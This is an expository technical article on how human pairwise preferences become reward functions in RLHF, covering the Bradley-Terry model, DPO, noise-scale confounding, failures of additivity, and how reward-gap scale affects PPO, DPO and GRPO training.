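# Adaptive Scaling of Preference Signals in RLHF and the Limits of the Fixed Bradley-Terry Model

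## How human comparisons become a reward function

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it when people can recognise a good answer, such as a helpful reply or a faithful summary, but nobody can write a formula for one. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives each answer a numerical score, the reward. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how the two are related, usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that goes back to work on chess results in the 1920s.

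### From prompts to a trained policy

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides the usual RLHF procedure into supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, in this way. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

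To train the reward model, the contractors ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts, with four to nine responses for each. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, so four responses gave 6 pairs and nine gave 36. The reward model was a language model with 6 billion parameters, with the last layer replaced so that it output a single number for a prompt and a response. It was trained to give the higher number to the response the contractor had ranked higher.

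The last phase used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. The language model being trained, called the policy, wrote a response to a prompt. The reward model scored the response, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm adjusted the policy towards higher scores. An earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), had used much the same method with pairs of summaries.

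A score out of ten would carry more information than a comparison, but people struggle to make such fine distinctions consistently. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found this when they tried absolute numbers in early experiments, as they report in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. In their synthetic tests, comparisons were almost as useful. People don't compare consistently either. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When Ziegler and colleagues had people pick the best of four texts, the researchers themselves agreed only about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%. Because people's choices vary this much, a model of them has to predict probabilities.

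### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Take one prompt, and write r(A) for the reward of response A. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The reward gap, Δ = r(A) − r(B), is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks A, so a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 and a gap of 3 means about 20 to 1.

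Training runs the formula backwards. The rewards are unknown, the choices are known, and the developer looks for rewards that make the observed choices as likely as possible. For a pair in which the rater chose A, the cross-entropy loss is

loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B)),

averaged over all pairs in the data. The slope of this loss with respect to the gap is −(1 − σ(Δ)). Its size is the probability that the model still gives to the choice the rater did not make.

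| Reward gap Δ (chosen minus rejected) | Predicted probability of the rater's choice | Loss | Gradient with respect to Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | −0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | −0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

The minus signs mean that widening the gap always lowers the loss. The gradient is largest in magnitude in the first row, where the reward model has the pair in the wrong order. At a gap of 3 it is about a tenth of its size at zero, so training shifts towards pairs that the model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

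The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers shows roughly how large these units are. If every pair were equally hard and labelers judged independently, two labelers would agree 73% of the time when each picked the better response about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.6. Real data surely mix near-ties with easy calls, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

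### Value plus noise

The logistic curve has a psychological interpretation, which economists call random utility. Each response has a fixed value to the rater. When comparing two responses, the rater perceives each one's value plus a separate random error, and picks the response with the higher perceived value. If A's fixed value is higher than B's, the rater usually picks A, but sometimes the errors make B look better. This happens more often when the two fixed values are close.

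The distribution of the noise determines the shape of the curve. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) covers the main cases. Gaussian noise gives the Thurstone-Mosteller model, whose curve is the cumulative normal distribution. Gumbel noise, which follows a skewed bell-shaped distribution that statisticians use for the largest of many random quantities, gives exactly the Bradley-Terry model. One old justification treats a sensation as the result of many small stimuli. The noise is Gaussian if the sensation depends on their average, and typically Gumbel if it depends on the strongest one. In practice the two fitted models are usually very similar, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience.

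Noise also sets the unit of the reward. Let s be the noise scale, which describes how widely the errors spread. The probability of choosing A is then σ((value of A − value of B) / s). The Bradley-Terry formula has no s because its rewards are values already divided by s, so a reward gap of 1 is a difference in value equal to s.

The idea of fluctuating judgment comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. Thurstone gave every item its own amount of fluctuation, and treated equal fluctuation for all items as the simplest of five cases, good enough for "rather coarse scaling". Ernst Zermelo published the logistic version for chess in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom implying that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. Economists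 call the formula the logit model. Kenneth Train traces its link with extreme-value noise, the family that includes the Gumbel distribution, to a result of Marley's that Luce and Suppes cited in 1965.

### The zero point is arbitrary

Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted probabilities or the loss, because they depend only on the gaps between rewards, and (r(A) + 10) − (r(B) + 10) = r(A) − r(B). The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because raters only compare responses to the same prompt. A reward of 4 is therefore meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses to that prompt. Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift their rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

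Multiplying all rewards by a constant, however, changes the predicted probabilities. Doubling them turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2, which raises the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.88. The zero point is arbitrary because preferences depend only on differences, but the logistic curve still fixes the scale. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), by Raheja and Pochhi, therefore goes too far in calling the reward "scale-free" on the ground that only differences matter.

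### What the policy does with the reward

A policy that simply maximised the learned reward would go wrong, because it could find responses that the reward model overrates. The usual remedy, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it, is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the model from the supervised phase. The policy maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference).

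The KL divergence is the average log ratio of the policy's probability of a response to the reference model's, taken over responses that the policy writes. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is valid and preserves some randomness in the output. The penalty also helped define their style tasks, since they asked raters about style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

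This objective has an exact solution. Write π(A) for the policy's probability of response A to the prompt, and ref(A) for the reference model's. The best policy is

π(A) = ref(A) × exp(r(A) / β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all responses to that prompt add up to one. To see why, call this policy the target and substitute it into the objective. For any policy whatever, the objective then equals β log Z − β × KL(policy, target). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is at its best, zero, when the policy equals the target.

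The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by the exponential of its reward divided by β, then normalizes by Z. A smaller β makes this reweighting stronger. Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt multiplies every exponential and Z by the same factor, so the policy does not change. Rafailov and colleagues state this as a lemma, alongside another showing that choice probabilities do not change either.

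PPO only approximates the formula. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues used a known reward function, a sentiment classifier, so they could compare the trained policy with an estimate of the optimal one. After 2 million training samples, the number used in their main experiments, the trained policy fell well short of the optimal reward for its KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap.

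### Direct Preference Optimization

Computing Z would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopelessly expensive. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that for preference learning nobody needs it. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), begins by taking logarithms in the formula for the best policy and solving for the reward:

r(A) = β log(π(A) / ref(A)) + β log Z.

The same equation holds for B, with the same Z, because both responses answer the same prompt. Subtracting one from the other removes Z:

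r(A) − r(B) = β log(π(A) / ref(A)) − β log(π(B) / ref(B)).

The right-hand side contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute. Putting it into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of the reward gap gives the DPO loss for a pair in which the rater chose A:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(A) / ref(A)) − β log(π(B) / ref(B))).

A developer can minimise this loss directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The quantity β log(π(A) / ref(A)) serves as the reward, and Rafailov and colleagues call it the implicit reward. They also prove that the substitution loses no generality. Under mild assumptions, for any reward function there is a policy whose implicit reward matches it up to a constant for each prompt.

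DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry curve and therefore the behaviour in the table above. Each pair's gradient is scaled by 1 − σ(Δ), where Δ is now the gap in implicit reward, so pairs ranked in the wrong order again get the most weight. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this factor and only raised the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, the language model could degenerate.

### What one label records

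*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes a typical dataset as a list of triplets, each containing a prompt, the response that won and the response that lost. A triplet does not record how strongly the rater preferred the winner. When an InstructGPT labeler ranked nine responses, for example, the pair of first and ninth entered the loss in the same form as the pair of first and second. Some datasets also contain graded ratings of how much better the winner was, but the standard loss does not use them.

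Trained reward models assign large reward gaps to some pairs of responses and small gaps to others. Suppose that 100 raters compare A with B and 73 choose A. If Δ is A's reward minus B's, the average loss over those labels is lowest where σ(Δ) = 0.73, which is a gap of about 1. A different link function (the curve that turns a gap into a probability) would convert the same 73% into a different gap. With a single label, no finite gap minimizes the loss. The gradient shrinks as the gap widens but never reaches zero, so the loss keeps falling for as long as training widens the gap.

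Repeated comparisons of the same pair are rare, though. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their queries to five labelers each to measure agreement. For most pairs, evidence from other pairs constrains the reward gap. Gaps add up under the Bradley-Terry model, so if A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 2, then A beats C by 3. Choice rates of 73% for A over B and 88% for B over C therefore imply 95% for A over C, even if nobody ever compared the two. The reward model also uses the same parameters for every text, so a label on one pair shifts the rewards of similar texts.

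Pukdee and colleagues showed that minimising the loss on this pooled data amounts to finding the Bradley-Terry model whose choice probabilities are closest, in KL divergence, to the real ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. If the real probabilities fit some Bradley-Terry model, and the network can represent it, then enough data will recover them. But a binary label records only which response won, not by how much, so the size of a reward gap has to come from the assumed curve and from patterns across many pairs.

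## What the fixed scale assumes, and what is learned when it is wrong

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people's choices follow a logistic link function, that the noise scale s is the same for every pair, and that log-odds add along a chain of comparisons, so the log-odds of A over C equal those of A over B plus those of B over C. If any of these assumptions fails, training still produces a reward for every response, but the formula no longer converts reward gaps into the correct choice probabilities.

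### How the assumptions fit together

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model from a more general one by making two separate assumptions: the difference between two responses' scores follows a logistic distribution, and the scale of that distribution is one.

Additivity follows from these two conditions if each response has a single fixed value, because the log-odds are then the value difference divided by s, and value differences add up. Additivity in turn implies the Bradley-Terry model. If log-odds add up, we can choose any response C and define the reward of every other response as its log-odds of beating C. The reward of A minus the reward of B is then exactly the log-odds of A over B, as the model requires. Hamilton and colleagues trace this derivation to a 1955 paper by Good. Additivity is therefore the part that choice data can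 test, and logistic noise with a constant scale is one possible reason for it.

Hamilton and colleagues take from Jech (1983) an argument for additivity that does not involve noise. Suppose A and C never meet, and an observer has to judge them by their results against B. The observer counts A as better if A beats B and B beats C, counts C as better if both results go the other way, and otherwise reserves judgment. The odds of A over C are then the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C, so the log-odds add. Jech called this the only correct method, a claim Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold". The method seems a reasonable way to fill in a missing comparison, but when raters see A and C side by side, their choices need not match those odds.

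Suppose raters compare three responses to one prompt and prefer A to B 73% of the time, B to C 73% of the time, and A to C 95% of the time. The log-odds are about 0.99, 0.99 and 2.94. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds for A over C should be the sum of the first two, about 1.99, which corresponds to a preference rate of 88%. The observed log-odds are almost one unit higher. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) also measures departures from the model on the log-odds scale.

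We can't tell from these numbers which assumption failed. Gaussian noise would hardly improve the fit, since it predicts 89%. A linear link function predicts 96%, close to the observed rate. But the logistic curve could also fit if raters judge A against C with about a third less noise than the other pairs. Or the responses may have no fixed values, for instance because raters notice a mistake in C only when they read it next to A.

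### Value and noise cannot be separated

Choices depend only on the value difference divided by the noise scale, s. Log-odds of 1 could mean a value difference of 1 with a noise scale of 1, or a difference of 5 with a noise scale of 5. This is harmless if s is the same for every pair, but if s varies, a large reward gap may mean either that one response is much better or that it is slightly better in a way that every rater notices.

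Economists met this problem in models of consumer choice. Their logit models estimate how much attributes such as price or quality matter to people, but each coefficient is a taste multiplied by a scale, where a larger scale means less noise. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere warned in 1993 that coefficients from two surveys can differ only because one group of respondents chose more consistently. In *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, Hess and Train (2017) show that because utility has no units, dividing the noise by a person's scale predicts the same choices as multiplying all that person's tastes by that scale. By noise they mean every influence on the choice that the researcher's model leaves out.

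Some economists hoped to estimate taste and noise separately. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, which Fiebig and colleagues published in 2010, gave each person a scale as well as individual tastes, and compared this model with simpler ones on ten datasets. Hess and Train argue that researchers who claim to have separated taste from noise this way are wrong. In their example, some appliance buyers may respond strongly to both rebates and cheap financing because they like both, or because little else affects their choice. Either way, the two coefficients rise together, and the model's single scale parameter can't distinguish the two causes. A better fit is therefore not evidence that some people choose more noisily than others. A researcher who interprets the parameter as noise has to assume that nothing else makes the coefficients rise and fall together.

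*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) applies similar reasoning to human feedback. In Xing's model, the log-odds that a rater prefers one answer to another equal the difference in their values multiplied by an attention factor, plus a default tendency, such as a liking for a familiar format. The attention factor corresponds to 1/s. Raters may split almost evenly because two answers are equally good, or because one has a serious error that is hard to spot. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small reward gap.

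If every pair can have its own noise scale, choices determine little beyond the order of the values. Xing proves that, even without default tendencies, any values that agree with the majority on each pair can reproduce the choice rates exactly. In the example above, values of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fit if the noise scale is about 0.7 for A against C and 1.0 for the other pairs. Values of 10, 1 and 0 also fit, with noise scales of about 9.0 for A against B, 1.0 for B against C and 3.4 for A against C. More labels would measure the 73% more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

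Choosing between them requires either an assumption about how the noise varies or information besides the choices. Xing reanalysed 31,854 trials in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, so the experimenters knew the true difference. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of that difference (about 0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. That is still little, and judging angles is very different from judging answers.

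### Data that a single score can represent

Pukdee and colleagues start from the recorded winners and losers instead of a theory of the rater. Let N(A, B) be how often A appears in the data as the winner and B as the loser. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model can represent the choice rates if and only if each response has some positive number h such that

N(A, B) / N(B, A) = h(A) / h(B)

for every pair that appears. The reward is then log h. In the example the ratio is 2.7 for A over B and again for B over C, so for A over C it would have to be 2.7 × 2.7, or about 7.3. It is 19.

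One way of collecting data meets this condition automatically. Suppose that for each prompt a developer draws the winner from one distribution of responses and the loser from another, independently. The choice rates then fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly, with

r(A) = log(p₊(A) / p₋(A)),

where p₊(A) is the probability of A among winners and p₋(A) its probability among losers. The converse is weaker. Any choice rates that fit a Bradley-Terry model could have come from such a procedure, but the actual winners and losers need not be independent. Developers can create the independence by pairing outputs of a good model with outputs of a bad one. They break it if they write the winner by editing the loser, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley-Terry model may then be wrong for the data.

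Even with a perfect fit, the reward depends on the choice of bad model, so it isn't a measure of quality. Suppose a response makes up 4% of the good model's output and 1% of the bad model's. Its reward is log 4, or about 1.4, relative to a response that both models write equally often. If the developer switches to a bad model that writes it 2% of the time, the reward falls to 0.7, although nobody's opinion of the response has changed.

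Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, find the same log ratio in the reward that DPO learns implicitly. They present the result as holding whether or not the Bradley-Terry assumption does, but they also assume that winners and losers are drawn independently from two distributions. By Pukdee and colleagues' theorem, this is enough to make the choice rates fit a Bradley-Terry model. The assumption they actually drop is that the scores reflect anyone's judgment of value.

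### What training finds when no score fits

When no set of scores matches the choice rates, training still finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to them in KL divergence, as Pukdee and colleagues proved. The loss for a single pair shows why. Let p be the true probability that raters choose A over B, and q the probability that the reward model predicts. Averaged over many labels for this pair, the loss is

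−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p, q).

H(p) is the entropy of the raters' choices, which measures how unpredictable they are. It doesn't depend on the reward, so training can only reduce the second term, the KL divergence between the true and the predicted choice. Over all pairs, training therefore minimises

the sum over pairs of w × KL(p, q),

where w is the share of all comparisons that involve the pair. Statisticians call the result a KL projection of the true preferences onto the Bradley-Terry family.

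At the best fit, the slope of the loss is zero, so for each response the sum of w × (q − p) over its opponents is also zero. The fitted model therefore predicts the right total number of wins for every response, even when it gets individual pairs wrong.

In the three-response example, suppose that raters compare every pair equally often. If A meets B once and C once, it wins 0.73 + 0.95 = 1.68 times on average. By symmetry the gap g between A and B is also the gap between B and C, so

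σ(g) + σ(2g) = 1.68,

which gives g ≈ 1.18. The fitted model predicts 77% for A over B and for B over C, and 91% for A over C. Every probability is wrong, although the order is right.

Different data would produce the same rewards. If raters preferred A to B and B to C 80% of the time, and A to C 88% of the time, A would again win 1.68 times on average, and B's and C's totals would also stay the same. The log-odds for A over C would now be too small for additivity instead of too large, so the learned rewards can't show in which direction additivity fails.

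Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem with synthetic data. They generated comparisons from known rewards, then shifted the choice rates around cycles of three responses in a way that left every response's expected wins unchanged. With 131,072 comparisons, the rewards learned from the original and altered data were about equally close to the known rewards, with root-mean-square errors of 0.10 and 0.07 respectively. The predicted choice rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original data and 6.6 for the altered data. They designed the shifts to keep the best-fitting rewards the same, but real violations will usually change the rewards as well.

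### The reward depends on which pairs people compare

The learned reward depends on the weights w, so a developer can change it by collecting different comparisons. In the table below, the choice rates stay at 73%, 73% and 95%, and only the relative number of comparisons changes.

| Comparisons of A and B : B and C : A and C | Gap, A to B | Gap, B to C | Gap, A to C | Predicted rate, A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
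| 1 : 1 : 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 88% |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 2.37 | 91% |
| 1 : 1 : 10 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 2.80 | 94% |
| 10 : 1 : 1 | 1.02 | 1.24 | 2.25 | 91% |

In the last row, raters favour A over B at the same rate as B over C, yet the learned gap from B to C is about a fifth larger. The many comparisons of A and B keep the learned gap between them close to its true log-odds, so the gap from B to C ends up further from its own.

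The order stays the same in all four rows, but it can change. Xing gives an example in which A, B and C have values of 2, 1 and 0, and the noise varies between pairs. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, so the majority picks the better response in every pair. But if each pair is compared equally often, B averages 1.28 wins for every two comparisons, one against each opponent, while A averages only 1.20. The fitted model therefore puts B above A and predicts that A beats B just 47% of the time. This reversal doesn't require biased raters or a shortage of data, but the example does need the noise scale for A against C to be ten times that for B against C, which is rather extreme.

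A developer could instead fix the weights in advance. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for leaderboards that rank language models. To compute its version of the Bradley-Terry score, the method estimates a choice probability for every pair, converts the probabilities to log-odds, and finds the scores whose gaps are closest to those log-odds in squared error, weighting every pair equally. For the three responses, this gives adjacent gaps of 1.31, however often raters compared each pair. The gaps are still a compromise between inconsistent log-odds. The method also requires every pair to have some chance of being compared, which is realistic for a few dozen language models but not for all the responses a model could write.

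If the choice rates do fit a Bradley-Terry model, the reward model can represent it, and the comparisons link all the responses, then the mix of pairs no longer changes what the reward model ends up learning, though it still affects how many labels a developer needs. Pukdee and colleagues bound the errors using two quantities, one of which is the size of the true reward gap. They call this the margin, a word used elsewhere for a target that a loss sets for the gap. A learned gap has the right sign whenever its error is smaller than the true gap, so a larger true gap allows a larger error.

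The other is connectivity, which describes how well the training comparisons constrain the rewards of the responses the developer cares about. For any two reward functions the model could learn, one can divide their mean squared disagreement about the reward gaps in the training pairs by the variance of their disagreement about the responses the developer cares about. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio over all such pairs of functions. It is close to zero if two reward functions can nearly agree on the training data and still differ widely on those responses. If the model can give each response in a fixed list any score, connectivity is exactly zero when the list splits into two groups with no comparisons between them.

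In synthetic tests, spreading out the true scores so that no two responses had similar scores improved accuracy, mainly when there were few comparisons. Accuracy was poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity was not enough to make it good. Pukdee and colleagues then trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets. They tested all the models on pairs from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset, using labels from another reward model.

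| Training data | Margin (learned reward) | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, so many of their comparisons may provide little information about general instructions. This could explain why SHP did better despite its smaller gaps. But there are only four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. UltraFeedback also had the advantage of matching the test data.

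### What a larger network can and cannot fit

A large enough neural network can give any score to any response, but it gives each response only one score. The gap from A to C must therefore equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. A ranking of nine responses produces 36 pairs but only 8 independent gaps. Xing states the general condition that scores can reproduce the log-odds only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. In the example, the loop from A to B to C and back to A sums to 0.99 + 0.99 − 2.94 = −0.96, so a network of any size that gives each response one score cannot reproduce those log-odds.

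The reply is stronger for datasets with only two responses per prompt. These contain no closed loops within a prompt, so a flexible enough network can match any choice rates. But such data provide no test of additivity, which the reward model still relies on later, when it places many new responses to the same prompt on one scale. A perfect fit to every pair would also leave value and noise confounded.

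Real votes depart somewhat from additivity, at least when people compare whole language models. Xing used data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from two models. After ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes were removed and only the largest connected group was kept, the data contained 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores can represent made up 4.2% of their total squared size. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty.

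This is fairly good evidence against a single score per language model, but the misfit is small. The best scores lost 0.0034 bits per vote, and part of that was sampling noise. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result (p = 0.06). The votes also come from many people and prompts, and pooling them can create loops even if each person's choices on each prompt are additive. The evidence about rewards for individual responses is therefore indirect.

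A network that takes both responses as input can represent loops in preferences. But it predicts the preference between two responses, so it no longer supplies a single reward for the policy to maximise.

Limits on what the network can express can also cause errors, even when choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves this for DPO, where the reward must come from the policy's own probabilities. If no available policy expresses the true reward, DPO finds the closest reward that an available policy can express, again weighting each pair by its number of comparisons.

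In their example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference model gives them equal probability, and the policy has a single parameter θ, which raises the first response and lowers the second. The implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, up to a constant. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO sets βθ to about 1, which matches the true gap between them. This puts the first response 2 above the second, when it should be 1 below. If every pair were compared equally often, the second response would correctly rank highest. A real language model has billions of parameters, so the example shows only that such reversals are possible.

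## How the size of a reward gap acts on the policy

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still produce a poor policy if its reward gaps are too large on some prompts and too small on others. The effect of an error in scale depends on whether the error is the same on every prompt and on how the training method uses the rewards.

### One wrong scale is harmless, several are not

The best policy under the KL penalty weights responses by exp(r / β). The reward r is value divided by the noise scale s, so the exponent is value / (s × β). If s is the same for every prompt, a developer can compensate for it by changing β, without knowing s. Developers usually try several values of β and keep the one that gives the best policy, which also corrects for s.

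*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) considers the case where a developer fixes the average KL divergence from the reference model instead of β. The best policy then stays the same if all rewards grow by the same factor, but generally changes if the factor differs between prompts.

Take two prompts with two possible responses each, A and B, which the reference model writes equally often. On both prompts A is better by a value of 1. The noise scale is 0.5 on the first prompt and 2 on the second, perhaps because B's mistake is obvious in one case and hard to find in the other. Raters choose A 88% of the time on the first prompt and 62% on the second, so the reward model learns gaps of 2 and 0.5. The policy's probability of writing A is σ(gap / β):

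| Rewards used | β | Probability of A, first prompt | Probability of A, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Learned rewards | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Learned rewards | 1 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Learned rewards | 2 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

Each prompt has a β that gives the right answer, but no single β works for both. At β = 1 the policy writes A 75% of the time on average. With the true values, it would write A 79% of the time on both prompts at the same average KL divergence. The learned rewards cause too much divergence on the first prompt, where A is already very likely, and too little on the second.

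Raters' choices reflect both how much better A is and how noisy their judgments are, so the reward gap can be small even when A is much better, if raters often miss it. Otherwise, a developer might want the policy to change little where raters disagree.

Some evidence from real training suggests that one β does not suit all data. In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut a small model's win rate from 42% to 33% when the paired responses were similar in quality, but helped when they differed widely in quality.

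### Which methods use the size of the gap

Best-of-n sampling doesn't use the size of the reward gap. The language model writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Any change to the rewards that preserves their order leaves the choice the same, even if the change differs from prompt to prompt. In the example above, best-of-n would treat the two prompts identically. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model with a perfect ranking is optimal for best-of-n. Unequal noise can still harm best-of-n, but only if it changes the order, as in Xing's example.

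PPO with a KL penalty uses the size of a reward gap directly. The algorithm raises the probability of a response in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the policy's average reward on that prompt, and the penalty counteracts this increase. The two effects balance at the policy given by the exponential formula, so a gap of 2 leads to a different policy than a gap of 0.5.

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove that DPO and reward-model RLHF have the same optimal policy whether or not people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, provided that the best-fitting rewards are finite. In the two-prompt example, DPO at β = 1 would also give 0.88 and 0.62.

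Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used to train its reasoning model R1, works differently. For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each one:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

A positive advantage raises a response's probability and a negative one lowers it. If every reward for a prompt doubles, the numerator and denominator of GRPO's advantage both double, so the advantages stay the same. Suppose a group of four contains response A twice and response B twice. The rewards are 2, 2, 0 and 0 on the first prompt and 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 on the second. Both groups get advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. This normalization removes the unwanted difference in scale between the two prompts.

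It would also completely remove a difference we want to keep. If A were a life-saving answer on one prompt and only a slightly better-worded answer on the other, the advantages would still be 1, 1, −1 and −1.

The division also doesn't remove distortions within a prompt. Suppose three responses have true values of 2, 1 and 0, but raters judge the best one with less noise, so the learned rewards are 4, 1 and 0. In a group with one of each, the true values would give advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The learned rewards give 1.37, −0.39 and −0.98, so training pushes down the middle response, which should have an advantage of 0.

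In a group of two, the standard deviation is half the gap between the rewards, so the advantages are always 1 and −1 unless the rewards are equal. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that the advantages therefore depend only on the sign of the difference. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that using groups of two amounts to learning from pairwise comparisons. More generally, they find that the policy GRPO settles on combines the reward with the reference model in a fundamentally different way from standard RLHF. The exponential formula therefore does not describe how GRPO responds to a reward gap.

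### The dispute over GRPO's division

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 examine whether to divide by the standard deviation at all. Most of them study mathematical problems, where a checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the standard deviation of its reward is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest at p = 0.5 and small for very easy and very hard problems.

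Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call the result a "question-level difficulty bias", because dividing by a small standard deviation gives the easiest and hardest problems extra weight. They note that reinforcement learning often normalises advantages, but usually across a whole batch, which treats all questions alike. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by standard deviation and another by response length, so its good results don't show the effect of either change alone.

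*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, in large groups, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes the training objective from the average success rate p to the average of 2 arcsin √p, whose slope is 1 / √(p(1 − p)). A small gain in success rate on a problem that the policy solves 1% of the time then counts about five times as much as the same gain on a problem it solves 50% of the time.

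*DisCO* (2025) objects that Dr. GRPO has its own difficulty bias, since it still weights questions by p(1 − p). This weighting seems more a consequence of maximizing the average success rate than a flaw. The factor p(1 − p) is the derivative of the success rate with respect to its log-odds, so it appears in any method that does gradient ascent on the average success rate. This doesn't settle whether that average is the right goal.

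The best case for keeping the division by the standard deviation comes from *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves that the curvature of a prompt's objective is at most proportional to its reward variance if each question has exactly one correct output. A large step can overshoot where the objective curves sharply. Dividing by the standard deviation gives smaller steps on high-variance prompts and larger ones on low-variance prompts, much like an adaptive step size.

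Ge and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on grade-school maths problems with three versions of GRPO. All three performed alike for the first 100 iterations. By iteration 300, the version that divided by each prompt's own standard deviation was about 3 percentage points ahead of the undivided version on easy problems and about 7 points ahead on hard ones. It also beat the version that divided by a single standard deviation for the whole batch. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the three versions finished about level. Ge and colleagues expected this because an adaptive step size is useful only when prompts differ.

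Other experiments are mixed:

- *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to express its uncertainty accurately. Removing the division raised the score by 0.06 on average across tasks.
- *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found no clear gain from removing both divisions when training agents that search for information.
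- In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, which studies rewards such as a bonus for diverse answers, the division shifted the balance between two answers at which training settles by up to 0.19. On a dataset of survey opinions it made no difference in groups of two and was slightly harmful in groups of four.

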